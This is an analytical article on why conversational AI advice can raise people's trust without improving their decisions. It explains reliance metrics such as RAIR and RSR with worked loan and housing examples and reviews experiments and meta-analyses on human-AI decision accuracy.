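# Why conversational AI advice can raise trust without improving human decisions

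## Trust, reliance and decision quality, and how each is measured

Conversational AI advice is guidance that a person gets by typing or talking with a computer system, usually a chatbot that runs on a large language model. People use these systems for advice about health, money, work and relationships. Experiments in psychology and human–computer interaction have repeatedly found that people often rate advice as more trustworthy when they get it through conversation than when they get the same advice in another form, yet they make no better decisions. Explaining this requires distinguishing trust (an attitude), reliance (a behaviour) and decision quality (an outcome).

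Take a person who has to decide whether a loan applicant is creditworthy. The screen shows eleven facts about the applicant, among them income, loan amount and credit history, and the person makes a choice. Then an AI system gives its own verdict, and a chat assistant answers questions about that verdict, such as which facts weighed most or what would have to change for it to flip. The person can now keep the first answer or change it. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, put 306 people through versions of this task, some with a chat assistant and some without. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI, meaning methods that show why a system gave the output it did.)

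Suppose a person makes ten decisions with advice from an AI. They might report afterwards that the system seemed dependable, which indicates trust, and they might have changed three answers to match the AI's, which indicates reliance. If seven of their final decisions are correct, their joint accuracy, or how often a person with AI advice ends up right, is 70%.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of trust from older research on automation, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behavior, so an observer can record it without asking the person. In the paper's example, a bank customer may distrust an adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available. A customer may also trust the adviser in general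 but reject one recommendation as wrong.

People's stated reliance on an AI system only partly predicts their tendency to follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.425, which means stated reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how far people agreed with the advice.

### Answering twice

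The loan experiment had people answer once alone and again after the advice. Most studies that try to measure reliance closely use this two-stage design. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The first answer records what the person would have said without help. If someone sees the AI's verdict straight away and agrees with it, researchers can't tell from the final answer whether the verdict changed the person's mind or they already thought so.

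The design comes from psychological research on advice-taking, in which an "adviser" gives advice to a "judge", who is responsible for the final decision. Raees and Papangelis cite a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley for this judge-adviser system. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) write in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that the adviser in this research was nearly always a person, and the advice was usually a number or a choice between two options. Judges relied more on advisers with a good record, and sometimes recognized an adviser's quality even when nobody told them who had been right.

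Jones and colleagues kept the basic design but replaced the fixed message with a live conversation. Their participants answered 30 questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions for up to five minutes each with an adviser, which was a chatbot in most of the experiments, and answered those five again. The confidence ratings can show when a person keeps an answer but becomes less sure of it, which a count of changed answers would miss.

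Committing to an answer before seeing the advice probably changes how people treat it, since they have something to compare it with. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) considers this an advantage, because a study of reliance should assume that people have their own prediction and also consult the AI's. Outside the laboratory, though, many people open the chatbot before they have an answer, so a study of that kind of use has no first answer to compare with the final one.

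### What trust questionnaires pick up

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it. A common instrument is Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (TiA). The loan experiment by He and colleagues used three of its subscales: one on reliability and competence, one on understanding and predictability, and a short one on trust itself. Each participant rated the statements in a subscale from one to five, and their score was the average of those ratings.

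The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, lists all 19 statements in the questionnaire. Some are directly about trust ("I trust the system", "I can rely on the system"). Others cover whether the system's state was always clear, whether the user understood why things happened, whether they have used similar systems before, and whether the developers take their well-being seriously. A fluent chat window could raise the clarity scores without making the person more willing to depend on the system. In the loan experiment, the groups differed significantly on only one of the three subscales, understanding and predictability. The questionnaire passes 8 of the catalogue's 13 checks. One of the checks it fails is whether the final statements capture trust as Körber defined it, a willingness to be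 vulnerable to the system's actions.

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published what is now the most widely used questionnaire in research on trust in AI, and they meant it to measure a single thing. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people use it to rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, and the answers fell into two clusters, trust and distrust. So a person can trust and distrust a chatbot at the same time, which a single total would not show.

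Many studies measure trust with only a few questions. Schemmer and colleagues used four statements, including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", which doesn't suit a program that sorts genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Other researchers ask for a single rating, or ask whether the person would use the system again. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, used the last question, calling it "intended reliance", when they compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts for 134 industrial decision-makers. This was reasonable because the dashboard made no recommendations, so they couldn't count how often people accepted its advice. They acknowledge that workload, usability and confidence may all affect the answer.

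Ease and pleasure of use are the hardest influences to keep out of trust ratings. *Designing Trustworthy User Interfaces* (2022), a literature review, distinguishes cognitive trust, which is based on how reliable a system seems, from affect-based trust, which depends on the user's feelings and is influenced even by how attractive the system looks. Most rating scales combine the two. In *To Trust or Not to Trust* (2022), for instance, a chat interface for housing recommendations raised both trust and satisfaction. We would expect this result if the chat had earned people's trust, but also if it were simply nicer to use.

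### Ten loan decisions

Behaviour is easier to record, but there are several ways to count it. Suppose a participant judges ten loan applications with advice from an AI that is correct on seven of them, the same accuracy as in the loan experiment. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Applications | Person's first answer | AI's advice | Person's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | right | right | right |
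| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1 | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Four fractions describe what this person did with the advice:

- Agreement rate: final answers that match the advice, out of all decisions. Here 8/10.
- Switch rate: changes to the AI's answer, out of the cases where the first answer differed from the advice. Here 3/5.
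- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): changes to the AI's answer, out of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right. Here 2/3.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): first answers kept, out of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong. Here 1/2.

RAIR and RSR come from Schemmer and colleagues. Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would settle every disagreement with the AI correctly.

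The 80 per cent agreement rate doesn't show how much this participant relied on the AI. On five of the eight applications where they agreed, they had already given the AI's answer before seeing it, so we can't tell whether the advice affected those decisions. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out of RAIR and RSR for this reason, but this leaves few cases per person. Of this participant's ten decisions, only two count towards RSR, and one different click would have made it 0 or 1. RSR is therefore more informative as an average over many people than as a measure of one person.

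Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this definition common but adds that the literature has never defined the term precisely. As a result, papers measure overreliance differently. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, count every agreement with wrong advice as overreliance, which gives this participant 2 out of 3. Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where wrong advice could replace a right answer, which gives 1 out of 2. A formula listed by Raees and Papangelis divides by all initial disagreements, which gives 1 out of 5. All three are defensible, so comparing overreliance figures across papers requires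 checking their denominators first.

Figliè and colleagues collect three tests for excessive reliance, and the tests also give conflicting results. One test is whether a person accepts advice more often than the AI is right. Our participant does (80 per cent against 70 per cent), and so relies too much by that test. Another is whether a person accepts wrong advice more often than right advice. Our participant does not, accepting 2 of 3 pieces of wrong advice and 6 of 7 pieces of right advice. The third is whether a person gives up right answers for wrong advice more often than they give up wrong answers for right advice. Our participant does not do this either (1 of 2 against 2 of 3).

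Accuracy also has a limitation, which becomes clear when other people get the same ten applications and start from the same first answers but respond to the advice differently.

| Response to the advice | Agreement rate | Switch rate | RAIR | RSR | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 5/10 | 0/5 | 0/3 | 2/2 | 6/10 |
| The participant above | 8/10 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 7/10 |
| Always follows it | 10/10 | 5/5 | 3/3 | 0/2 | 7/10 |
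| Settles every disagreement correctly | 8/10 | 3/5 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 9/10 |

The person who follows the AI blindly is exactly as accurate as the participant who exercised some judgement. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that where an AI outperforms people, accepting all its recommendations raises their accuracy, so better results do not prove that anyone has learned to tell good advice from bad. The perfect judge has the same agreement and switch rates as our participant but gets two more loans right.

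Only the perfect judge achieves complementarity, which is joint accuracy above that of both the person alone (6/10) and the AI alone (7/10). Schemmer and colleagues make this their test of appropriate reliance, so they apply the term to overall results rather than to a single choice. For their own experiment, they picked hotel reviews so that the AI, normally right 86 per cent of the time, was right on exactly half. Participants who saw the AI's verdicts without explanations did not achieve complementarity, as their accuracy was 55.5 per cent before the advice and 53.9 per cent after it. Their RAIR was 30 per cent, meaning that they accepted the AI's correct advice in fewer than a third of the cases where they needed it, and their RSR was 72 per cent. They still rated their trust in the AI at 4.45 on a seven-point scale, a little above the midpoint. The AI's error rate was artificially high,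 so the percentages are little guide to present-day chatbots, but they do show that people's stated trust in an AI can differ from how much they rely on it.

Calibration is the match between trust or confidence and actual accuracy. If the loan AI is right about seven times in ten, a person who expects that rate is well calibrated, and one who expects nine in ten trusts it too much. Even a well-calibrated person may not know which three verdicts are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish between random and systematic errors. If an AI's mistakes follow no pattern, the best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate overall, the AI or the person. People can improve on that only if the mistakes have a pattern they can learn to spot.

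### When a decision counts as better

These measures require a known correct answer. In the hotel task, researchers knew which reviews were fake because crowd workers had written them on request. Jones and colleagues chose questions with objectively correct answers for the same reason. Even then, counting correct answers treats all errors as equal, although a bank usually loses more by lending to someone who defaults than by turning away a good customer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework* therefore scores decisions by their expected payoff. It compares this with the payoff an ideal decision-maker could expect from combining the person's prediction and the AI's in the best possible way. The difference shows how much useful information people failed to use.

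Many of the questions people ask chatbots have no known correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice. Raees and Papangelis make it about generative AI in general, noting that existing measures were developed around classification tasks, such as judging whether someone is creditworthy. RAIR and RSR can't be computed for decisions like whether to leave a job or confront a friend, because both require knowing who was right. A researcher can still count how often people did what the chatbot suggested, but that measures reliance rather than decision quality.

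Consequences can stand in for correctness. A study can ask people about their well-being some weeks later and compare their answers with those of a control group, which shows whether the advice helped on average but not which decisions were good. Financial outcomes are more concrete, but a sensible investment can still lose money, so a study needs many participants for luck to average out, and money is seldom all that a person wanted from the decision. Later regret comes closest to the person's own standards, but it is also the measure most exposed to the adviser's influence. People see only the outcome of the option they chose, and a chatbot that made them confident in a poor choice might also make them regret it less.

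## How people can follow advice more and be right no more often

When someone answers a two-option question before and after seeing an AI's answer, advice that agrees with them almost never changes anything. If the AI disagrees, exactly one of them is right. Advice can therefore raise accuracy only when the person gives up a wrong answer for a right one, and lower it only when they give up a right answer for a wrong one. Adding these up gives an identity:

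joint accuracy = accuracy alone + (rate of following when only the AI is right × how often only the AI is right) − (rate of following when only the person is right × how often only the person is right)

The two rates of following advice are RAIR and one minus RSR. The identity is true by definition and does not explain behaviour. It also holds with more than two options, as long as the final answer is always either the person's first answer or the AI's. Trust is not a term in it, so once someone has committed to a first answer, trusting the adviser more can change their accuracy only by changing the two rates. If it raises both, the rise in RAIR increases accuracy and the fall in RSR reduces it.

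### Two people with the same score

In a hypothetical set of 100 decisions, the person alone is right 60 times and the AI 70 times. Their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the person is right or wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 42 | 18 |
| Person wrong | 28 | 12 |

The person and the AI disagree on 46 decisions. Two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, both start from this position. Ana follows the AI in 40% of the 28 cases where only it is right and in 30% of the 18 cases where only she is right. On average, she gains 11.2 correct answers and loses 5.4, which leaves her with 65.8 correct answers. Ben follows the AI much more often, in 60% of the cases where only it is right and 61% of those where only he is right. On average, he gains 16.8 and loses 11.0, so he also ends up with 65.8.

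Ana switches in 36% of disagreements and Ben in 60%. Ben relies on the AI more by any behavioural measure, and he would probably rate it higher on a questionnaire too. But his additional switching gains him 5.6 right answers and loses him 5.6. The AI is right in 28 of their disagreements and Ben in 18, so for each percentage point he adds to his rate of following right advice, his rate of following wrong advice can rise by about 1.6 points before his accuracy falls.

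The loan experiment by He and colleagues produced a similar pattern. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and another could also question a large language model assistant. The first group switched to the AI's answer in 31% of disagreements and the second in 57%. People with the assistant were better at accepting right advice (RAIR 0.48 against 0.35) but far worse at resisting wrong advice (RSR 0.11 against 0.57). Their accuracy was 63%, against 62% without it.

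These rates are averages of participants' individual rates, so they don't fit the identity exactly. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten loans, and the comparison mixes the effect of conversation with the effect of getting any explanation at all. Still, it shows that a large rise in reliance can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

### When people cannot tell good advice from bad

Ben follows right and wrong advice at nearly the same rate. In the pure version of his case the two rates are equal, and the identity becomes much simpler. The person's accuracy and the AI's both include the 42 decisions that both get right, so the difference between 28 and 18 is the same as the difference between 70 and 60. This gives:

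gain in accuracy = following rate × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

Someone who follows the AI in a random half of their disagreements therefore gains half of its ten-point lead and scores 65. This holds even if the person's and the AI's errors are correlated. If the AI is only as accurate as the person, following it more often in this way doesn't raise the score, and if the AI is less accurate, it lowers the score.

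The next table keeps Ana's and Ben's following rates fixed and varies the AI's accuracy. The person alone is still right 60% of the time, and errors are still independent.

| AI's accuracy | Ana | Ben | Always follows | Settles every disagreement correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.0% | 53.7% | 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 70% | 88% |
| 90% | 72.6% | 77.9% | 90% | 96% |

Ben's readiness to follow the AI's advice helps him if the AI is more accurate than he is. With a 90% accurate AI it does, and anything that made Ana trust that AI more would probably help her too. This situation is now common. In the newest meta-analysis of people working with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that AI alone significantly outperformed people alone on decision tasks. Publication takes time, so many of the experiments they pooled must have used models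 weaker than those of late 2026, and the AI's lead has probably grown since. Greater trust therefore often, but not always, fails to improve decisions, and we should expect this failure less often on questions where the AI is much more accurate than the user.

The top row shows the risk. A chatbot that is excellent on average can still be poor on some kinds of question. In the table, Ana and Ben don't adjust when this happens, which is a realistic assumption because people often fail to notice that an adviser is unreliable.

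People who always follow the AI can also be no more accurate than it is. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider two-option tasks in which people see the advice immediately and either accept it or choose the other option. They prove that if people can't tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy never exceeds the AI's. With a 70% accurate AI, someone who accepts 70% of its advice at random will be right only 58% of the time, because most of the advice they reject is correct.

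People who can tell good advice from bad may do much better than people who accept advice equally often but can't. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the range for an AI that is right two times in three. Someone who accepts two-thirds of its advice could be right anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of the time, depending on which third they reject.

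Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate how much of an AI's advice people must accept to have any chance of beating its accuracy. They must accept more than 40% of the advice from a 70% accurate AI, and more than 80% from a 90% accurate one. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch, so a person who frequently overrules it can't beat it, even with good judgement.

A study that reports only accuracy can also miss opposite changes in behaviour. In one of their hypothetical cases, two kinds of explanation each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first cuts acceptance from 50% of the advice to 30%, and people become as selective as possible. The second raises acceptance to 90%, and every rejection is a mistake.

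Selection can add less when the person and the AI tend to get the same questions wrong. If the AI is right on every question that the person gets right, it is right in all ten of their disagreements, and the person can't improve on its answers by choosing between them. Questions that are hard for people are often hard for AI systems too, so the 88% in the worked example is probably too high.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

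In experiments where people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, researchers who count errors often find that most of the loss came from overreliance, even though people would have done better by following the AI every time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* treats this as a contradiction in the usual definition of appropriate reliance and resolves it by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

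To do this, the paper asks how well its ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers, would do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The drop from the unrestricted ideal to the restricted one is the reliance loss, the cost of following too much or too little. The remaining drop, down to the real person's score, is the discrimination loss, the cost of following in the wrong cases. (The paper divides both by the most that combining the two answers could add over the better of the person and the AI, so that different studies are comparable.)

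Suppose the case details in the worked example always reveal who is right, so the ideal score is 88. The losses, in correct decisions out of 100, are as follows.

| | Share of disagreements in which they follow | Actual score | Best score at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 36% | 65.8 | 76.6 | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| Ben | 60% | 65.8 | 87.8 | 0.2 | 22.0 |
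| Always follows | 100% | 70 | 70 | 18 | 0 |

Ben follows the AI almost exactly as often as he should, since it is right in 61% of their disagreements. His reliance therefore looks well calibrated if measured only by its overall level. Nearly all of his loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, and a more trustworthy-looking interface wouldn't fix that. Ana also follows it in the wrong cases, but she follows it too rarely as well, so she would gain from following it more often even if she got no better at choosing when.

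The paper applies this method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, along with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with advice were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. Adding explanations didn't raise their accuracy, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely too much on the AI. In the reanalysis, participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss was discrimination loss. The main calculation overstates what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, because it treats every case in the data as fully predictable. However, a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

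A reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews found that the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only marginally from also using their answers. The experiment could therefore show whether people learned to defer to a better judge, but it could show very little about whether people and the AI would do better together than either would alone. Telling participants how accurate the AI was helped them more than highlighting words in the review did. Both groups lost a similar amount by following the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss), but people who knew its accuracy lost less by misjudging when to follow it (discrimination loss).

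### Evidence from many experiments

As of October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They express each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, conventionally a medium-sized effect. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. On average, then, AI assistance helped people, but leaving the task to the stronger of the two would have worked better.

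The comparison with the better of the two is based on only 171 results from 54 experiments, and leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the deficit to 0.20. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, since smaller experiments reported larger effects. Results also vary greatly between experiments, and the pool combines measures of accuracy, speed and creative quality. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, while the authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. None of this seems likely to reverse the general pattern, which also appeared in an almost entirely different set of studies two years earlier.

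That earlier analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. It found that human-AI combinations scored 0.23 below the better of the two working alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination scored 0.46 above people alone. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI alone.

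Arithmetic explains part of this. People who can't tell good advice from bad will do worse than a stronger AI unless they always follow it, and worse than they would alone if they ever follow a weaker one. Gains from a weaker AI therefore require people to have followed its advice in the right cases.

A pair of tasks from one experiment, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, illustrates this. The AI was 73% accurate on both.

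| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, the AI was 18 points more accurate than people working alone, and its advice raised their accuracy by 14 points. They could have gained as much by following it in 78% of disagreements, chosen at random. On the bird task, following the AI at random would have lowered their accuracy, so the nine-point gain must have come from judging when to follow it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Some participants also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on that type of case, which may have helped.

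*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes from this literature that on decision tasks where the AI is already stronger, adding a human has repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. This describes the scores fairly, but the people involved may still have had useful judgement. Ana finishes four points below the AI even though she follows right advice more often than wrong advice.

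The medical evidence is thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies. Two of them measured diagnostic or interpretive accuracy, and their combined estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large harm or a large benefit. In two others, which scored diagnosis and management together, clinicians did about five percentage points better with a language model than without one. Clinicians with AI did not always outperform the AI alone.

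An analysis of 52 clinical studies of medical AI in general found that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones (abstract in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a post on the HIFA health-information forum). We would expect this from the identity if juniors start further behind the AI.

All these analyses compare people who have AI help with people who don't, or with the AI alone. None compares a chatbot with the same advice in another form. A person can do much better with a chatbot than with no help and still gain no accuracy from the conversation itself.

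### Trust that saves time or effort

One could argue that trust is worth having even when accuracy doesn't improve, if it gets people to use a helpful system at all or to reach the same answer with less work. Vasconcelos and colleagues give this view some support. They argue that people who accept advice without checking it are often reasonably weighing effort against reward, and in one of their maze-solving experiments, overreliance fell when correct answers earned participants more money. If Ben reached his 65.8% in half the time Ana took, he arguably made the better choice.

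The argument for encouraging people to trust and use AI advice holds only where the AI is more accurate than they are. In the worked example, someone who ignores the AI stays at 60% accuracy, while someone who starts following it moves towards 70%. Encouraging trust does harm where the AI has no such lead.

Saving time is a separate benefit from accuracy, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a randomized study by Guido and colleagues in which people working with AI screened cancer patients for trials as accurately as people who read the charts by hand, in substantially less time. But across three studies of clinicians using language models, Wang and colleagues found no overall time saving. Clinicians using the models took 0.4 minutes longer on average, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

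Conversation can also take longer than reading a verdict. In the loan experiment, participants who could talk to the language-model assistant spent 62 minutes on the study on average, against 22 minutes for those who saw only the AI's verdict. Participants would presumably have finished sooner if He and colleagues had not required them to view at least two kinds of explanation in each conversation. Those who could chat spent 40 minutes longer on average, and their accuracy was one percentage point higher, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

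Following the AI more often can save effort, but it also means losing more accuracy if the AI gets worse. Ben and Ana score the same with a 70% accurate AI, but if its accuracy falls to 50% on unfamiliar questions, Ben loses about twelve points and Ana about seven. The time saved is probably worth that risk when choosing a restaurant, but it may not be when making a decision about medication, especially if the person has stopped checking the AI's answers and so has no way to find out that it has got worse.

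## The same advice in a chat window and in an ordinary interface

To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers have to give everyone the same advice and vary only the interface. They usually compare a chat window with a web form, a dashboard or a page of search results. Results are mixed on whether people trust the chat version more. Most experiments find little difference in how often people reach the right answer. Where a chat-like interface clearly changed accuracy, it improved accuracy when its answers were reliable and reduced it when they were wrong.

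### Finding a house

In the 2022 housing experiment, *To Trust or Not to Trust*, participants played a student looking for somewhere to live in the Dutch city of Delft. Each scenario listed three or five requirements, such as a maximum rent, and exactly one house in the database met them all. Some participants entered the requirements in a web form, while others gave them to a scripted chatbot, not a large language model. The system then recommended one house, and participants could accept it or search the full list themselves. The recommendation was always wrong for half of each group, and right for the other half if they had entered the requirements correctly.

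The researchers recruited 240 people and gave each of them two searches. After removing incomplete submissions, they had 456 searches by 228 people.

| Interface | Recommendation | Trust (1 to 5) | Opened the full list | Chose the right house | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | right | 3.87 | 38% | 65% | 3.5 |
| Web form | right | 2.35 | 72% | 63% | 4.6 |
| Chat | wrong | 3.45 | 65% | 42% | 3.9 |
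| Web form | wrong | 2.37 | 86% | 53% | 5.3 |

People trusted a chatbot that was always wrong much more than a web form that was right (3.45 against 2.35). Chat users did notice quality to some extent, and rated the accurate chatbot above the inaccurate one. Web users rated the accurate and inaccurate forms about the same.

When the recommendations were wrong, chat users chose the right house 42% of the time, compared with 53% for web users. The researchers report no significance test for this difference, and it could be due to chance. A rough two-proportion test gives a z of about 1.5, below the conventional threshold of 1.96, and even this overstates the evidence because the test treats each person's two searches as independent.

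The evidence for a difference in checking is much stronger. The same rough test gives a z of about 3.6 for the gap between 65% and 86%, or about 2.5 if each person's two searches count as one.

When the recommendation was wrong, people could find the right house only by opening the list. Chat users who opened it chose correctly about 65% of the time, and web users about 61%. So people who checked did about equally well with either interface, and if the chatbot lowered accuracy, it was because fewer of its users checked. When the recommendation was right, skipping the check didn't reduce chat users' accuracy, and they finished about a minute sooner.

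The trust scores are harder to interpret. Each averages the answers to 26 questions, in eight categories, from a questionnaire on people's experience of recommender systems. Six of those categories, including ease of use and the adequacy of the interface, also make up the study's separate satisfaction score, so trust and satisfaction were almost certain to rise together. The checking rates are better evidence that chat users relied more on the recommendation, although a long list may also be less inviting to open from a chat window.

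### Ten loans, five interfaces

The loan experiment by He and colleagues is more informative because it included a dashboard and three kinds of chat. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision, and each of the five groups had 61 or 62 people:

- The first group saw only the AI's verdict.
- The dashboard group could also open five kinds of explanation from a row of tabs. These covered how a given fact affects creditworthiness in general, which facts weighed most in this verdict, the smallest change that would reverse it, what the AI would decide about an altered applicant, and the steps of a decision tree.
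- A menu chatbot offered the same five explanations through buttons and drop-down lists in a chat window.
- An "evaluative" chatbot worked in the same way but steered people towards their own reasons.
- An assistant running on GPT-4 let people type whatever they liked and used the same five explanation tools to answer.

The evaluative chatbot drew on a proposal that decision aids should present evidence for and against a person's judgement instead of defending a recommendation. Before seeing any advice, all participants named the three facts that mattered most to their first answer. The evaluative chatbot suggested explanations about those facts and showed participants how their criteria compared with the AI's.

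The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published averages, as explained below.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | Evaluative chatbot | GPT-4 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Agreement rate | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
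| Right verdicts agreed with (of 7) | 5.30 | 6.05 | 6.30 | 5.95 | 6.10 |
| Wrong verdicts agreed with (of 3) | 2.10 | 2.55 | 2.60 | 2.55 | 2.80 |

No group matched the AI's own 70%, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = .059).

The group using the GPT-4 assistant got 63% of the loans right, although the accounting identity implies that the assistant should have made decisions worse. With the assistant, people followed right advice only modestly more often, while the rate of following wrong advice (one minus RSR) rose from 0.43 to 0.89. In a pilot, 20 people working without AI got about 60% of the loans right. Starting from that figure and assuming independent errors, the identity predicts an accuracy of about 57% with the assistant and 62% with the verdict alone.

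The prediction fails mainly because RSR is an average of individual rates, each based on three decisions at most. Fortunately, there is a way to avoid the problem. Everyone made the same ten decisions, each with two possible answers, so the agreement rate and the accuracy together determine how many right and wrong verdicts a group ended up agreeing with:

right verdicts agreed with + wrong verdicts agreed with = 10 × agreement rate

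right verdicts agreed with + (3 − wrong verdicts agreed with) = 10 × accuracy

Solving these gives the last two rows of the table. Compared with people who saw only the verdict, people with the GPT-4 assistant agreed with 0.8 more right verdicts and 0.7 more wrong ones, a net gain of 0.1 correct loan decisions per person. The rise in overreliance was smaller than it appears from the RSR figures.

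Most of the extra agreement came from having explanations in any form. The dashboard alone raised agreement by 0.75 of a loan for right verdicts and 0.45 for wrong ones. Replacing the dashboard with the GPT-4 assistant added only 0.05 for right verdicts and a quarter of a loan for wrong ones.

People may have agreed with wrong verdicts partly because of how He and colleagues chose the loans. The model was highly confident in two of its three mistakes, so an accurate account of its reasoning would probably have looked as convincing for those as for a correct verdict. Even people who saw no explanations agreed with about two of the three wrong verdicts.

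### What the loan experiment can show about chat

He and colleagues write in their abstract that the conversational interface can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but their tests give little support for this. Self-reported understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the menu or evaluative chatbot, and none of the three trust subscales differed significantly between the dashboard and any kind of chat. On the understanding and predictability subscale, the only difference they found was between people who had explanations and people who had none. Later in the paper, they describe the advantages over the dashboard as slight, which is closer to what they found.

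The GPT-4 assistant was not the most trusted system either. On all three subscales, its average fell between those of the verdict-only group and the other explanation groups, though the differences were not significant. Yet its users were the most inclined to give up right answers for wrong advice, so ranking the interfaces by questionnaire scores would not have shown which one had the most overreliance.

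They also understood the AI least well by an objective measure. After seeing the advice, participants again named the three most important facts about each applicant, and the researchers compared these with the facts that had weighed most in the AI's verdict. People with the GPT-4 assistant did significantly worse than people with the dashboard or either of the other chatbots. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning they felt they understood the AI better than they did. This fits the results, but the researchers did not test it directly.

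Conversation itself may not explain the results for the GPT-4 assistant, because more than the interface changed. People who used it looked at a different mix of explanations. They opened the charts of how one fact affects creditworthiness in general an average of 3.6 times per person, compared with 13.5 with the menu chatbot, and used three of the other tools more. They sent 1,946 messages, about three per loan. Some people asked the assistant for its own opinion of the applicant, so they may have used it as a second adviser.

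The researchers also added this group in a follow-up they hadn't preregistered. Participants were randomly assigned among the other four groups but not to this one, so some of the difference could come from who happened to sign up.

The menu chatbot is a cleaner test of the chat format, since it offered the same explanations as the dashboard to people recruited in the same way. The two did not differ significantly in accuracy or on any measure of reliance. The menu chatbot was the only version whose users were significantly better than the verdict-only group at accepting right advice. But the overall test for RAIR gave p = .026, which misses the stricter threshold of .0125 the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses. The fall in RSR easily meets that threshold. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explanations made people worse at resisting wrong advice than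 that they made people better at accepting right advice.

The evaluative chatbot, which steered the conversation towards people's own reasons, made no significant difference to trust or reliance compared with the menu chatbot. When people had first disagreed with the AI, 55% of their final answers were right with the evaluative chatbot, against 52% with the menu chatbot. The steering may have come too late, because people had already seen the AI's verdict. Everything the chatbot showed them also came from the model that had produced that verdict, so an adviser with independent evidence might do better.

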